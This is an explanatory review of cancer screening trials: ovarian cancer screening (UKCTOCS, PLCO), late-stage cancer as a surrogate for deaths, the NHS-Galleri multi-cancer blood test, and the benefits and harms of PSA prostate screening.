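
Between 2001 and 2005, the researchers randomised 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74. They offered annual multimodal screening to 50,640 women, an annual transvaginal ultrasound to 50,639, and no screening to the other 101,359. Screening ended in 2011, after a median of eight annual screens, and women attended about 80% of their scheduled screens. The researchers used national registries to follow all three groups until June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after randomisation. A committee that did not know each woman's group judged the causes of death.

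The figures below come from *Mortality impact, risks, and benefits of general population screening for ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023). A positive result here means a woman went on to have surgery or a biopsy for suspected cancer, so the figures describe the whole sequence of tests.

| | Multimodal screening | Ultrasound screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 72.2% |
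| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 28.8% | 9.1% |
| Unnecessary operations | 489 | 1,630 |
| Unnecessary operations per 10,000 annual screens | 14 | 50 |
| Unnecessary operations per cancer found by screening | 2.3 | 10 |

*Recommendations and Choices* cites a proposed standard that an effective ovarian cancer screening test should have a specificity above 99%, a sensitivity above 75% and a positive predictive value of at least 10%. Multimodal screening met all three requirements, while ultrasound narrowly missed two.

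About 1% of women in the multimodal group and about 3% in the ultrasound group had an unnecessary operation, in which surgeons found a benign growth or normal ovaries. Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016) reported in *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* that 3.1% of these operations in the multimodal group and 3.5% in the ultrasound group had complications.

### Why the first results raised hopes

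Jacobs and colleagues published the trial's first mortality results, which covered deaths up to the end of 2014. Deaths from ovarian cancer were 15% lower with multimodal screening than without screening, but the confidence interval ran from 30% lower to 3% higher. Most of the apparent benefit came late. The reduction was 8% in the first seven years and 23% in the next seven.

When the researchers excluded women they estimated already had cancer when they joined, the reduction in ovarian cancer deaths rose to 20% overall and 28% after the seventh year. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in this analysis, although the confidence interval for the 20% figure still included zero. The Cancer Letter's *Trial of 200,000 Women Shows Screening Can Reduce Ovarian Cancer Mortality* reported the 20% figure.

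Some of the researchers had a financial interest in Abcodia, a company that marketed the algorithm as a test. The physician Molly Brewer reports that the test left the market after the US Food and Drug Administration warned that no screening test had been shown to reduce ovarian cancer deaths in women at average risk.

A delayed benefit was plausible because screening cannot prevent many deaths in its first few years, when most of the women who die already had advanced cancer. Among the unscreened women who died of ovarian cancer, the median time from randomisation to death was more than eight years. The researchers therefore extended the follow-up to see whether the difference in ovarian cancer deaths between the screened and unscreened groups would grow.

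The trial team also changed the main statistical test. The original, based on a Cox model, works best if screening reduces the death rate by the same proportion throughout, so it can easily miss a late effect. In 2019 the team wrote to 12 outside experts (Burnell, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021, *UKCTOCS update*). Of the 11 who replied, eight favoured a test that allowed for a delay and three wanted to keep the original, one of them so that the team would not appear to have changed the test to get a significant result. Before analysing the new deaths, the team chose the "versatile test", which combines three tests designed to detect early, constant and late differences. Neither the original test nor the new one found a significant reduction, so the change did not affect the conclusion.

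### The final results

*Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reported 296 deaths from ovarian or tubal cancer among 50,625 women in the multimodal group and 619 among 101,314 unscreened women. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over the whole follow-up, was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.10), meaning the rate was 4% lower with screening. In the ultrasound group, 291 of 50,623 women died of these cancers, and the hazard ratio was 0.94 (0.82 to 1.08).

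The late benefit did not appear in the new data. From 2015 onwards, the death rate was 5% higher in the multimodal group than in the unscreened group, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 30% higher. Part of the earlier benefit also depended on how doctors classified the cancers. The first analysis left out cancers of the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen. The researchers later reclassified nearly all of these as ovarian or tubal. Including them would have cut the original reduction in deaths from 15% to 11%.

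A small benefit remains possible. Menon and colleagues estimated that, 18 years after randomisation, multimodal screening had prevented 37 deaths per 100,000 women, with an interval from 139 deaths prevented to 65 additional deaths. In 2016, Jacobs and colleagues estimated that screening prevented one death for every 641 women screened, or 156 per 100,000, which is outside that interval.

### Why finding cancers earlier prevented so few deaths

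Compared with no screening, multimodal screening raised the incidence of stage I cancer by 47.2% (confidence interval 19.7% to 81.1%) and lowered that of stage IV by 24.5% (2.0% to 41.8%). But the incidence of stage III cancer, which is far more common than stage IV, hardly changed, so the combined incidence of stages III and IV fell by only 10.2% (confidence interval from a 21.3% decrease to a 2.4% increase).

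The trial's data give the number of deaths to expect from this stage shift. The first column of the table below shows half the number of cancers in the unscreened group, because that group was twice as large as the multimodal group. For each stage, the expected deaths are the number of cancers in the multimodal group multiplied by the share of unscreened patients diagnosed at that stage who died.

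| Stage | Cancers without screening | Cancers with multimodal screening | Share who died without screening | Expected deaths with screening | Actual deaths with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 106 | 155 | 9.4% | 15 | 23 |
| II | 36 | 42 | 32.9% | 14 | 16 |
| III | 255 | 242 | 76.7% | 186 | 190 |
| IV | 104 | 78 | 83.7% | 65 | 62 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 | 76.9% | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 508 | 522 | | 283 | 296 |

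The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows because of rounding and one death missing from the published breakdown by stage. Without screening, a group of this size would have had about 309 deaths. The stage shift should therefore have reduced deaths by only about 8%, even if patients diagnosed through screening did as well as others at the same stage. Diagnosing a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV makes little difference because 77% of patients diagnosed at stage III die, compared with 84% at stage IV.

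In fact, 296 women died, a fall of about 4%. Chance could explain the 13 deaths above the expected number, but most of them were in women with stage I cancer, and the type of cancer is a likely explanation.

High-grade serous cancer, a fast-growing type, causes most ovarian cancer deaths. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer*, examined the cases diagnosed by the end of 2014. About half of the women with this type at stage I died of it, whether or not they had been offered screening, compared with about 90% at stage III. The multimodal group had 37 stage I cancers of this type, compared with 34 in an unscreened group twice as large. Screening therefore added dangerous cancers to a stage that otherwise contained many slow-growing tumours, which raised the stage's death rate.

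Repeating the calculation for high-grade serous cancer alone gives about 210 expected deaths in the multimodal group, compared with 223 without screening. The actual number was 205, so these women did about as well as their stage and type of cancer would predict. The early cancers were not unusually deadly for their type, but women with stage I high-grade serous cancer had a much worse prognosis than the overall survival figures had suggested.

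The small fall in deaths from this type might be real. Among women who developed it, 21% in the multimodal group and 14% in the unscreened group had not died of it 18 years after randomisation, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Survival was measured from randomisation, which largely avoids lead-time bias. But the result only just reached statistical significance in an exploratory analysis, and the difference disappeared when the researchers included every woman in the two groups.

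Long follow-up also made the stage shift look smaller, because doctors diagnosed 225 of the 522 cancers in the multimodal group more than a year after screening ended, too late for screening to help. The analysis of high-grade serous cancer largely avoids this problem, but the reduction in deaths in that analysis was still only about 8%.

High-grade serous cancer may spread too early for annual screening to catch it. It often begins in a fallopian tube as a small growth, which can shed cells into the abdomen before it becomes an invasive cancer. In mathematical models, such a growth takes six or seven years to become invasive and then spreads quickly. If so, a test that detects only invasive cancer would have little time to find it before it spreads. Menon and colleagues also noted in 2021 that most stage I tumours of the aggressive types are probably 0.4 to 1.3 cm across, and so difficult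 to see on a scan.

Overdiagnosis was at most a small part of the reason. The rate of ovarian and tubal cancer was 67.7 per 100,000 women a year with multimodal screening and 65.4 without it. This 3.5% difference (rough confidence interval 7% lower to 15% higher) is a much smaller excess than in the Mayo lung trial. Most of the additional early cancers in UKCTOCS would probably otherwise have appeared later, at a more advanced stage.

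### The American trial

The PLCO trial randomised 78,216 women to usual care or to annual ovarian screening, with CA-125 tests for six years and transvaginal ultrasound for the first four. In *Effect of screening on ovarian cancer mortality*, Buys, Partridge and colleagues reported 118 deaths from ovarian cancer in the screened group and 100 in the usual-care group after up to 13 years. The death rate was 18% higher with screening, but the confidence interval ranged from 18% lower to 71% higher.

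Screening in PLCO also led to unnecessary surgery. Of 3,285 women with false positive results, 1,080 had an operation, and 163 of those (15%) had at least one serious complication.

PLCO used a fixed CA-125 cutoff of 35 and, unlike UKCTOCS, found no shift towards earlier stages. *Ultrasound Monitoring of Extant Adnexal Masses* also criticises the trial for having no standard plan for treating women with abnormal results, some of whom waited up to nine months for treatment. Either weakness could have hidden a benefit, but *Major milestones in translational oncology* cites a later analysis which found that using ROCA in PLCO would not have significantly reduced deaths. In *Extended mortality results for ovarian cancer screening in the PLCO trial*, Pinsky, Yu and colleagues followed the women for longer and found no late benefit either, with 187 deaths in the screened group and 176 in the usual-care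 group, a risk ratio of 1.06 (0.87 to 1.30).

### Could better treatment change the result?

Earlier diagnosis in UKCTOCS improved some of the treatment that followed. Among women with high-grade serous cancer, 61% of the multimodal group had surgery as their first treatment, compared with 42% of the unscreened group. Surgeons removed all visible cancer in 46% of the multimodal group and 30% of the unscreened group. But the share who received combination chemotherapy, usually the best drug treatment, was almost the same, at 55% and 56%.

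Menon and colleagues think this probably contributed to the lack of benefit. They add that guidelines did not recommend chemotherapy for all women with early high-grade serous cancer until 2013, after screening had ended. An earlier change could not have made much difference by itself, because only 14 women in the multimodal group had this cancer at stage IA or IB, when chemotherapy had been optional, and eight of them received it anyway. Wider use of combination chemotherapy at later stages might have helped more, but the trial did not test that.

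Treatment has also improved since 2011, with more extensive surgery and new targeted drugs. Menon and colleagues caution that most of these advances have delayed the cancer's return more than they have lengthened life. Better treatment would not necessarily make screening more useful, because if it helped women with advanced cancer as much as those with early cancer, early diagnosis would offer no greater advantage than before.

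*Screening, Risk Reduction Strategies, and Clinical Management of Unaffected Carriers* reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend ovarian cancer screening for women at average risk. Menon and colleagues want health services to adopt a new test only after a randomised trial has shown that it reduces deaths. In 2021 they expected this to take more than a decade.

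## Can fewer late-stage cancers stand in for fewer deaths?

The UKCTOCS researchers recruited their first women in 2001 and published their final death counts in 2021. Screening trials that count cancer deaths typically follow people for ten to twenty years, according to Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*. If the test works, people will have died during those years because they were not offered it.

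Many researchers would therefore like to count late-stage cancers (usually stage III or IV) as a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the one that matters. Late-stage diagnoses come sooner than deaths and are often more common, so a trial can detect an effect on them more easily. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of effective screening. The trials detected a fall in late-stage cancer 76% of the time and a fall in deaths only 37%.

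### What a surrogate has to predict

For nearly every cancer, patients diagnosed late are more likely to die of it than patients diagnosed early. Stage is therefore a good guide to an individual patient's outlook. But a trial can use late-stage cancers as a substitute for deaths only if the effect of screening on late-stage cancer predicts its effect on deaths. That prediction would fail if the tumours that screening caught early still killed as many patients as they would have without screening.

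Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy model the favourable case, in which a cancer caught early by screening is exactly as dangerous as any other early cancer. Their equation simplifies to:

fall in deaths = fall in late-stage cancers × (L − E) / (L + r·E)

L is the share of late-stage patients who die of the cancer, E is the share of early-stage patients who do, and r is the number of early-stage cancers per late-stage cancer when no one is screened. The table applies the formula to the values in the simulations, which were loosely based on past trials.

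| Cancer | L | E | r | Fall in deaths if late-stage cancers fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 17% |
| Prostate | 28% | 4% | 3 | 12% |
| Ovary | 70% | 25% | 0.4 | 11% |
| Bowel | 65% | 20% | 1 | 11% |
| Breast | 40% | 10% | 2 | 10% |
| Liver | 95% | 85% | 0.75 | 1% |

In lung cancer nearly all the deaths come from late-stage disease, so cutting late-stage diagnoses by a given percentage cuts deaths by almost the same percentage. The link is weaker in breast cancer, because a third of the deaths come from tumours diagnosed early and many late-stage patients survive. Diagnosing liver cancer early hardly helps, because most patients die whether it is found early or late. *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024), from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, adds the opposite case of a cancer that doctors can cure at any stage. Finding it early may spare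 the patient some treatment but does not prevent a death.

### Evidence from past trials

In a 2024 meta-analysis in *JAMA*, Feng and colleagues compared the fall in late-stage cancer with the fall in deaths across 41 randomised screening trials. The correlation was 0.92 for lung cancer and 0.99 for ovarian cancer, though the ovarian figure came from only four trials. It was 0.70 for breast cancer, 0.39 for bowel cancer and −0.69 for prostate cancer, and the confidence intervals for these three all included zero. A further 10-point reduction in late-stage cancer went with a further reduction in deaths of 7.5 points for lung cancer, 4 for bowel cancer and about 3 for breast cancer.

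Rebolj and colleagues gathered 57 trials and found a correlation of 0.69 across all cancers (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84), with 0.91 for lung, 0.79 for breast and 0.58 for bowel cancer. They saw potential in the surrogate but wanted more research. A third meta-analysis, of 33 trials, was the most favourable. The test maker GRAIL lists it as *Strong association between reduction of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality* (2024).

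These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 14 of the 57 trials counted late-stage cancers after screening ended but before the main count of deaths. Most of the evidence therefore shows that the two outcomes correlate when measured at about the same time, but a useful surrogate must predict the effect on deaths years ahead.

Two Chinese trials of liver cancer screening show that a large drop in late-stage cancers does not always bring a drop in deaths. Screening nearly halved late-stage disease in both. Deaths fell by 37% in the Shanghai trial, which used ultrasound and a blood test, but did not fall in the Qidong trial, which used blood tests alone. The confidence intervals for deaths overlap, so chance may account for some of the difference.

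The share of cancers diagnosed late is a worse surrogate for deaths than the rate of late-stage cancer in the whole group, because extra early diagnoses lower the share even if nobody avoids a late one. In a Danish trial of CT screening for lung cancer, the share fell by 41%, but the rate of late-stage cancer was 12% higher with screening and deaths 3% higher. Across all the trials, the share correlated only weakly with deaths (0.30).

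Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy doubt that correlations across trials can show whether fewer late-stage cancers mean fewer deaths. In their simulations, a perfect surrogate had an average correlation with deaths of 0.61, but the correlation still averaged 0.41 when screening reduced late-stage cancer without preventing any deaths. This is because some screened groups, by chance, start with fewer dangerous cancers, so they have fewer late diagnoses and fewer deaths regardless of the effect of screening.

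They also give the example of attendance at screening. In a set of similar trials of a test that works, deaths would fall most where most people attended, so attendance would look like an excellent surrogate for deaths. It would be worthless in a new trial where everyone attended but the hospitals took months to follow up positive results. They recommend checking the reasoning behind a surrogate directly, for instance by finding out whether tumours the test can detect are deadlier than others at the same stage.

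### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, is a blood test for many cancers at once. It checks DNA fragments in the blood for chemical patterns typical of cancer, and predicts which organ the cancer is in. GRAIL funded and sponsored NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of such a test to report results. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*.

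The trial recruited people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England and took blood from them at up to three yearly visits. The researchers tested one group's blood and stored the other's. Participants learned their group only if they tested positive, in which case a nurse told them and the National Health Service (NHS) investigated. Everyone could continue ordinary NHS screening.

Reports disagree about the number of participants. Of the 142,826 people who consented, the researchers randomised the 142,250 who gave a first blood sample, assigning 71,122 to testing and 71,128 to the control group. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942 participants.

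The primary outcome was the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian, that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The researchers' simulations had predicted a fall of about 20%, but 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had such a diagnosis. The table gives the rate in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

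| | Whole trial | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages III and IV | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Stage IV alone | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |

The interval for the primary outcome excludes a fall of more than 8% over this follow-up, which lasted a median of 17 months after the third round. The tested group had fewer stage IV diagnoses (342 compared with 397) but more stage III diagnoses (360 compared with 287).

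The test produced few false positives. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a specificity of 99.55% and a positive predictive value of 52%, compared with 3.6% for CT in the National Lung Screening Trial. The predictive value fell from 58.0% in the first round to 50.4% in the second and 45.8% in the third, mainly because the first round had already found many of the existing cancers.

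Sensitivity was much lower, at 30.7% for all cancers diagnosed within a year of a test. For the 12 main types, it was 63.4% in the first round and about half in the later ones. Across the three rounds, the test found 366 cancers diagnosed at stage I or II and missed 1,413. Many of the missed cancers were prostate cancers, which may matter less, but missing so many early tumours limits how many late-stage cancers the test can prevent.

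### How much does the fall in stage IV count for?

The investigators give most emphasis to the results for stage IV, where patients' prospects are worst. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, said on the NHS-Galleri website that stage IV diagnoses had fallen by more than 20% and that the effect had grown by the third year. That figure is for the second and third rounds; over the whole trial, the fall was 14%. Sasieni and colleagues add that finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV does not improve the primary outcome, although the patient may have better treatment options. They also found that 21% fewer cancers were diagnosed in an emergency. Cancers diagnosed this way usually have a poor outlook.

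They attribute the missed target to the first round, which found a backlog of existing cancers, many at stage III. This is plausible, and it is a reason to keep following the participants. But it does not justify judging the test by the later rounds alone, which probably had fewer late-stage cancers partly because the first round had already found some at stage III or IV.

The evidence that the effect on stage IV grew is also weak. If the effect had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one between the first and third rounds would still arise by chance in about a quarter of trials. Under the trial's rules, formal testing stopped when the primary outcome failed, so the stage IV result is a lead for further research.

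Even if the fall is real, the number of deaths it prevents depends on which cancers were found earlier and at what stage. In UKCTOCS, stage IV diagnoses fell by a quarter but deaths from ovarian cancer fell by only about 4%, because stage III was nearly as deadly. The difference in survival between the two stages is larger for some other cancers. Galleri was most sensitive to liver and bile duct cancers, finding 32 out of 36, but earlier diagnosis helped least for liver cancer in the table of simulated cancers. Treatment has improved since the trials behind that table, but nobody can convert a count of stage IV cancers of different types into a number of deaths prevented.

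Before the results came out, Robbins, who worked on the *JAMA* meta-analysis, warned in a statement from IARC (2024) that even a successful NHS-Galleri trial would leave it uncertain whether the test saved lives. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test* that, after publication, a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial gave an "unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

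American regulators have found the decision harder. McGill's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes a split among the Food and Drug Administration's advisers, one of whom changed his vote twice. The agency had still not decided in October 2026, when The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reported that Anthony Letai, director of the National Cancer Institute, thought the data did not support widespread use.

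### What the mortality data could show

The researchers will first repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data. They then plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, in about mid-2027 and mid-2030. A clear fall in deaths would show that the primary outcome had missed a real benefit, and would justify the emphasis on stage IV.

An unclear result is more likely, because the trial is too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. Suppose 500 people in the control group eventually die of the 12 cancers, and each of the 55 stage IV diagnoses avoided prevents a death, which is surely too generous. Deaths would fall by 11%, and the trial would have only about a 43% chance of detecting the difference. Before the results came out, the modelling study *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* predicted that cancer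 deaths would fall by only 6% to 9% over five years. If the two groups had equal numbers of deaths, the data would rule out a reduction of more than about 12%, but not the smaller one that the study predicted.

Longer follow-up should also show how much overdiagnosis the test causes. So far 3,637 people in the tested group have been diagnosed with cancer, compared with 3,400 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues think overdiagnosis is unlikely, citing a study in which patients with positive Galleri results survived about as long as other patients with cancer. But those patients already had a diagnosis, so their survival is weak evidence about tumours that would never have been found without screening.

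The stored blood could make the comparison of deaths much more sensitive. Only about 1% of people tested positive in the first round, and the other 99% dilute any effect on deaths. By testing the control group's first samples, researchers could identify the roughly 700 people who would have tested positive and compare deaths in that group with deaths among the 722 people who were told they had tested positive.

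## Does PSA screening do more good than harm?

PSA screening prevents some deaths from prostate cancer. It also leads doctors to diagnose, and often treat, many men whose cancer would never have caused symptoms. Most researchers accept both effects but disagree about whether the lives saved justify the harm.

Prostate cancer is common and usually grows slowly. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades preventive care, estimates that an American man has about a 13% lifetime risk of being diagnosed with it and a 2.5% risk of dying of it. Its *Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2018) also describes autopsy studies of men who died of other causes, which found prostate cancer in more than 20% of those in their fifties and more than a third of those in their seventies. A test that detected every prostate cancer would therefore diagnose far more men than the disease would kill.

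### What the test measures

Both normal and cancerous prostate cells make prostate-specific antigen (PSA), some of which passes into the blood. Cancer can raise the level, but so can benign enlargement of the prostate, an infection, recent ejaculation or hard exercise. Doctors have usually investigated levels above 3 or 4 nanograms per millilitre.

The *American Cancer Society Guideline for the Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Wolf, Wender and colleagues, 2010) estimated the test's accuracy at those two cutoffs. High-grade cancers are those whose cells look most abnormal under a microscope.

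| PSA cutoff | Sensitivity for any prostate cancer | Sensitivity for high-grade cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 21% | 51% | 91% |
| 3.0 | 32% | 68% | 85% |

A sensitivity of 21% would be very poor for most screening tests, but it matters less for PSA because many of the cancers it misses are harmless, and the men who have them are better off not knowing. Sensitivity for high-grade cancer matters more, and even at the lower cutoff the test misses about a third of these tumours.

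Most raised PSA results are false alarms. In the largest European trial, 16% of men had a raised PSA at their first test, and biopsies found cancer in 24% of those men, according to Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025). That is about 38 cancers among 160 raised results for every 1,000 men tested. Repeat testing increases a man's chance of having a false alarm. At the trial's Swedish site, which used a cutoff of 3 and tested men every two years, more than 45% of those who attended every round had at least one within ten years.

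### From a raised PSA to treatment

For most of the test's history, a man with a raised PSA went straight to a needle biopsy of the prostate. Biopsies can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and about 1% lead to complications that need hospital care. If the samples contain cancer and it has not spread, the usual choices are surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy, or active surveillance. Under active surveillance, doctors repeat the PSA test and often the biopsy, and treat the cancer only if it appears to be changing.

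Surgery and radiotherapy often have lasting side effects. According to the USPSTF, about one in five men who have surgery develop long-term urinary incontinence and need pads, and two in three have long-term erectile dysfunction. About 3 in 1,000 die during or soon after surgery. More than half of men who have radiotherapy develop erectile dysfunction, and up to one in six have lasting bowel problems.

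### The European trial

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993. Researchers in eight countries randomised 162,236 men aged 55 to 69, offering one group repeated PSA tests and not inviting the other. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after a median of 23 years, prostate cancer mortality was 13% lower in the screening group (confidence interval 5% to 20%), an absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points (0.10 to 0.34).

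Multiplying the deaths prevented per 1,000 men by the extra diagnoses per death prevented gives the number of extra diagnoses per 1,000 men.

| | After 16 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited for each death prevented | 628 | 456 |
| Extra diagnoses for each death prevented | 18 | 12 |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Extra diagnoses per 1,000 men invited | 29 | 26 |

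*The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, a sceptical Sensible Medicine commentary on the trial, gives almost the same excess of diagnoses after 23 years, 27 per 1,000. The number of extra diagnoses hardly changed between the two reports, so the ratio improved mainly because screening had prevented more deaths. After such a long follow-up, most of the 26 extra diagnoses are probably overdiagnoses.

The figure of 12 includes only the diagnoses that would not have happened without screening. Tampere University's press release incorrectly describes it as one death prevented for every 12 men diagnosed. The trial's results imply that more than 100 men per 1,000 in the screening group were diagnosed with prostate cancer, which is about 50 diagnoses for each death prevented.

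The relative reduction in deaths was about 20% in earlier reports. Anssi Auvinen, one of the trial's leaders, says the effect starts to fade once screening stops and largely disappears within nine years. The relative reduction therefore shrinks over time, as it did in the National Lung Screening Trial. The absolute benefit still grew because slow-growing cancers like those caught by screening eventually killed men in the control group.

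Screening also spared some men from living with advanced cancer. At four of the trial's sites, the rate of metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) after 12 years was 7.05 per 1,000 men in the screening group and 10.14 in the control group, a reduction of 30%. Counting only deaths leaves out this benefit, which matters because metastatic prostate cancer can be painful for years.

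The benefit varied between countries. Prostate cancer deaths fell by 42% in Sweden but by 9% in Finland, the largest site, where the drop could be due to chance. The Swedish researchers tested men every two years and used a low cutoff, whereas many other sites tested every four years. More intensive screening may well prevent more deaths, but the USPSTF points out that it also leads to substantially more false positives, biopsies and overdiagnosis.

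The trial was too imprecise to show whether detecting prostate cancer prolongs life. Overall mortality was the same in both groups, and Sensible Medicine argues from this that detection does not prolong life. But the confidence interval for the difference in overall mortality extends about 0.5 percentage points in each direction, so the trial could not have detected a real reduction of 0.22 points. The Two-County trial had the same limitation.

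### Why the American trial found no benefit

The PLCO trial offered one group of American men annual PSA tests for six years and gave another group usual care. After almost 15 years, the death rate from prostate cancer was 4% higher in the screening group, with a confidence interval from 13% lower to 24% higher.

Many men in the usual-care group also had PSA tests. Andriole and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* that 40% of the usual-care group had a test in the first year and 52% in the sixth, compared with about 85% of the screening group. The USPSTF therefore treats the trial as a comparison of organised screening with testing on request.

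If annual PSA testing lowers a man's risk of dying of prostate cancer by 20%, and 85% of the screening group and 50% of the control group are tested, the screening group should have about 8% fewer prostate cancer deaths. The PLCO trial's confidence interval easily includes that result, so the trial could have missed a benefit of this size. It is good evidence that adding invitations to already widespread testing did little, but weak evidence about screening compared with no screening.

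### One invitation instead of many

The British CAP trial randomised general practices rather than individual men. The practices had 415,357 eligible men in all, and those in one group were invited for a single PSA test. The trial was limited by low uptake, as most of the invited men were never tested and only about a third had a valid result. After ten years, the prostate cancer death rate was almost identical in the two groups, at 0.30 per 1,000 men a year in the invited group and 0.31 in the other.

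A small difference had appeared by 15 years. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) reported that 0.69% of the invited group and 0.78% of the control group had died of prostate cancer. The relative reduction was 8% (confidence interval 1% to 15%), or one death prevented for about every 1,100 men invited. Low-grade cancers were found in 2.2% of the invited group and 1.6% of the control group, which is about seven extra cancers for each death prevented.

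Both CAP and the European trial found that screening prevented deaths, but the benefit was small and slow to appear. A single test gives less benefit than repeated testing, although low attendance in CAP explains part of the difference between the trials.

### Does immediate treatment save lives?

Another British trial, ProtecT, compared three ways of managing prostate cancer found by PSA testing. It randomised 1,643 men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, an early form of surveillance based mainly on PSA tests. Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*.

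| After 15 years | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men randomised | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Deaths from prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Metastatic disease | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |

Chance could easily explain the differences in deaths, but 45 deaths in all are too few to rule out a real effect. The rough confidence interval for surgery compared with monitoring runs from two-thirds fewer deaths to 50% more. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, describes the increase in metastatic disease under monitoring as small. The rate was four to five percentage points higher than with surgery or radiotherapy, which is nearly double, and some of those men may yet die of the disease.

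Screening can prevent some deaths even though immediate treatment made so little difference to deaths in ProtecT. The trial compared immediate treatment with monitoring in men who already had a diagnosis, rather than screening with no screening. About 60% of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, many because their cancer seemed to be progressing. Most participants also had low-risk tumours. Screening probably prevents deaths mainly among the minority with more dangerous cancers, for whom ProtecT provides little evidence.

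ProtecT also gives a better estimate of how much harm treatment causes, because randomisation separates the effects of treatment from those of age. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan et al., 2023) found that 18% to 24% of men in the surgery group used pads for urinary leakage between the seventh and twelfth years, compared with 9% to 11% of the monitoring group. After seven years, 18% of the surgery group and 30% of the monitoring group had erections firm enough for intercourse. Surgery clearly caused harm, but some of the men who had erectile dysfunction after surgery would have had it anyway.

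### Weighing deaths against side effects

In the European trial, screening led to 12 extra diagnoses for each death it prevented. If all 12 men had surgery, two or three would become incontinent and eight would have erectile dysfunction, at the Task Force's rates. Whether preventing one death justifies these harms depends on how much each outcome matters to each man.

Quite small differences in values can change the answer. The median age at death from prostate cancer in the United States is 80, and a man who avoids it at that age can expect to live roughly eight more years. Suppose that the eight men with erectile dysfunction live with it for 20 years each, or 160 years. The benefit of screening then equals the harm if a man considers a year with erectile dysfunction to be worth 5% less than a healthy one. He would gain from screening only if he minded the condition less than that.

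This calculation leaves out incontinence, biopsies and worry, which count against screening. It also leaves out the metastatic cancers that screening prevents, and it counts erectile dysfunction that would have come with age as a harm of treatment. More detailed models include these effects, but they still require a figure for how bad each side effect is, and men differ on that.

MRI before biopsy and active surveillance are both meant to reduce the harm for each death prevented. If they do, the answer will depend less on such preferences.

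### How MRI and surveillance change the balance

An MRI scan can show which men with a raised PSA have a suspicious area in the prostate. Men with a clear scan can skip the biopsy, and for the others, doctors can aim the needle at the suspicious area. The Göteborg-2 trial in Sweden tested this approach in men aged 50 to 60. In one group, men with a PSA of 3 or higher had an MRI and a standard set of samples taken from across the prostate. In the other group, only men with a suspicious scan had a biopsy, and doctors sampled only the suspicious area.

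Hugosson and colleagues (2022) reported in *Prostate Cancer Screening with PSA and MRI Followed by Targeted Biopsy Only* that using MRI to target biopsies halved the share of men diagnosed with clinically insignificant cancer, from 1.2% to 0.6%. These tumours have a Gleason score of 6, the lowest that pathologists usually report. Detection of clinically significant cancer fell from 1.1% to 0.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing 2 significant cancers per 1,000 men could still matter, since screening in the European trial prevented only about 2 deaths per 1,000. A later report, after about four years, found that insignificant cancers were still 57% less common with the MRI approach and found no sign that it had allowed more advanced cancers to develop.

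MRI has limits as a standalone screening test. Lin cites a British study in which MRI showed a lesion in one in six symptom-free men invited for a prostate check. Scanning all men could therefore produce new doubtful findings.

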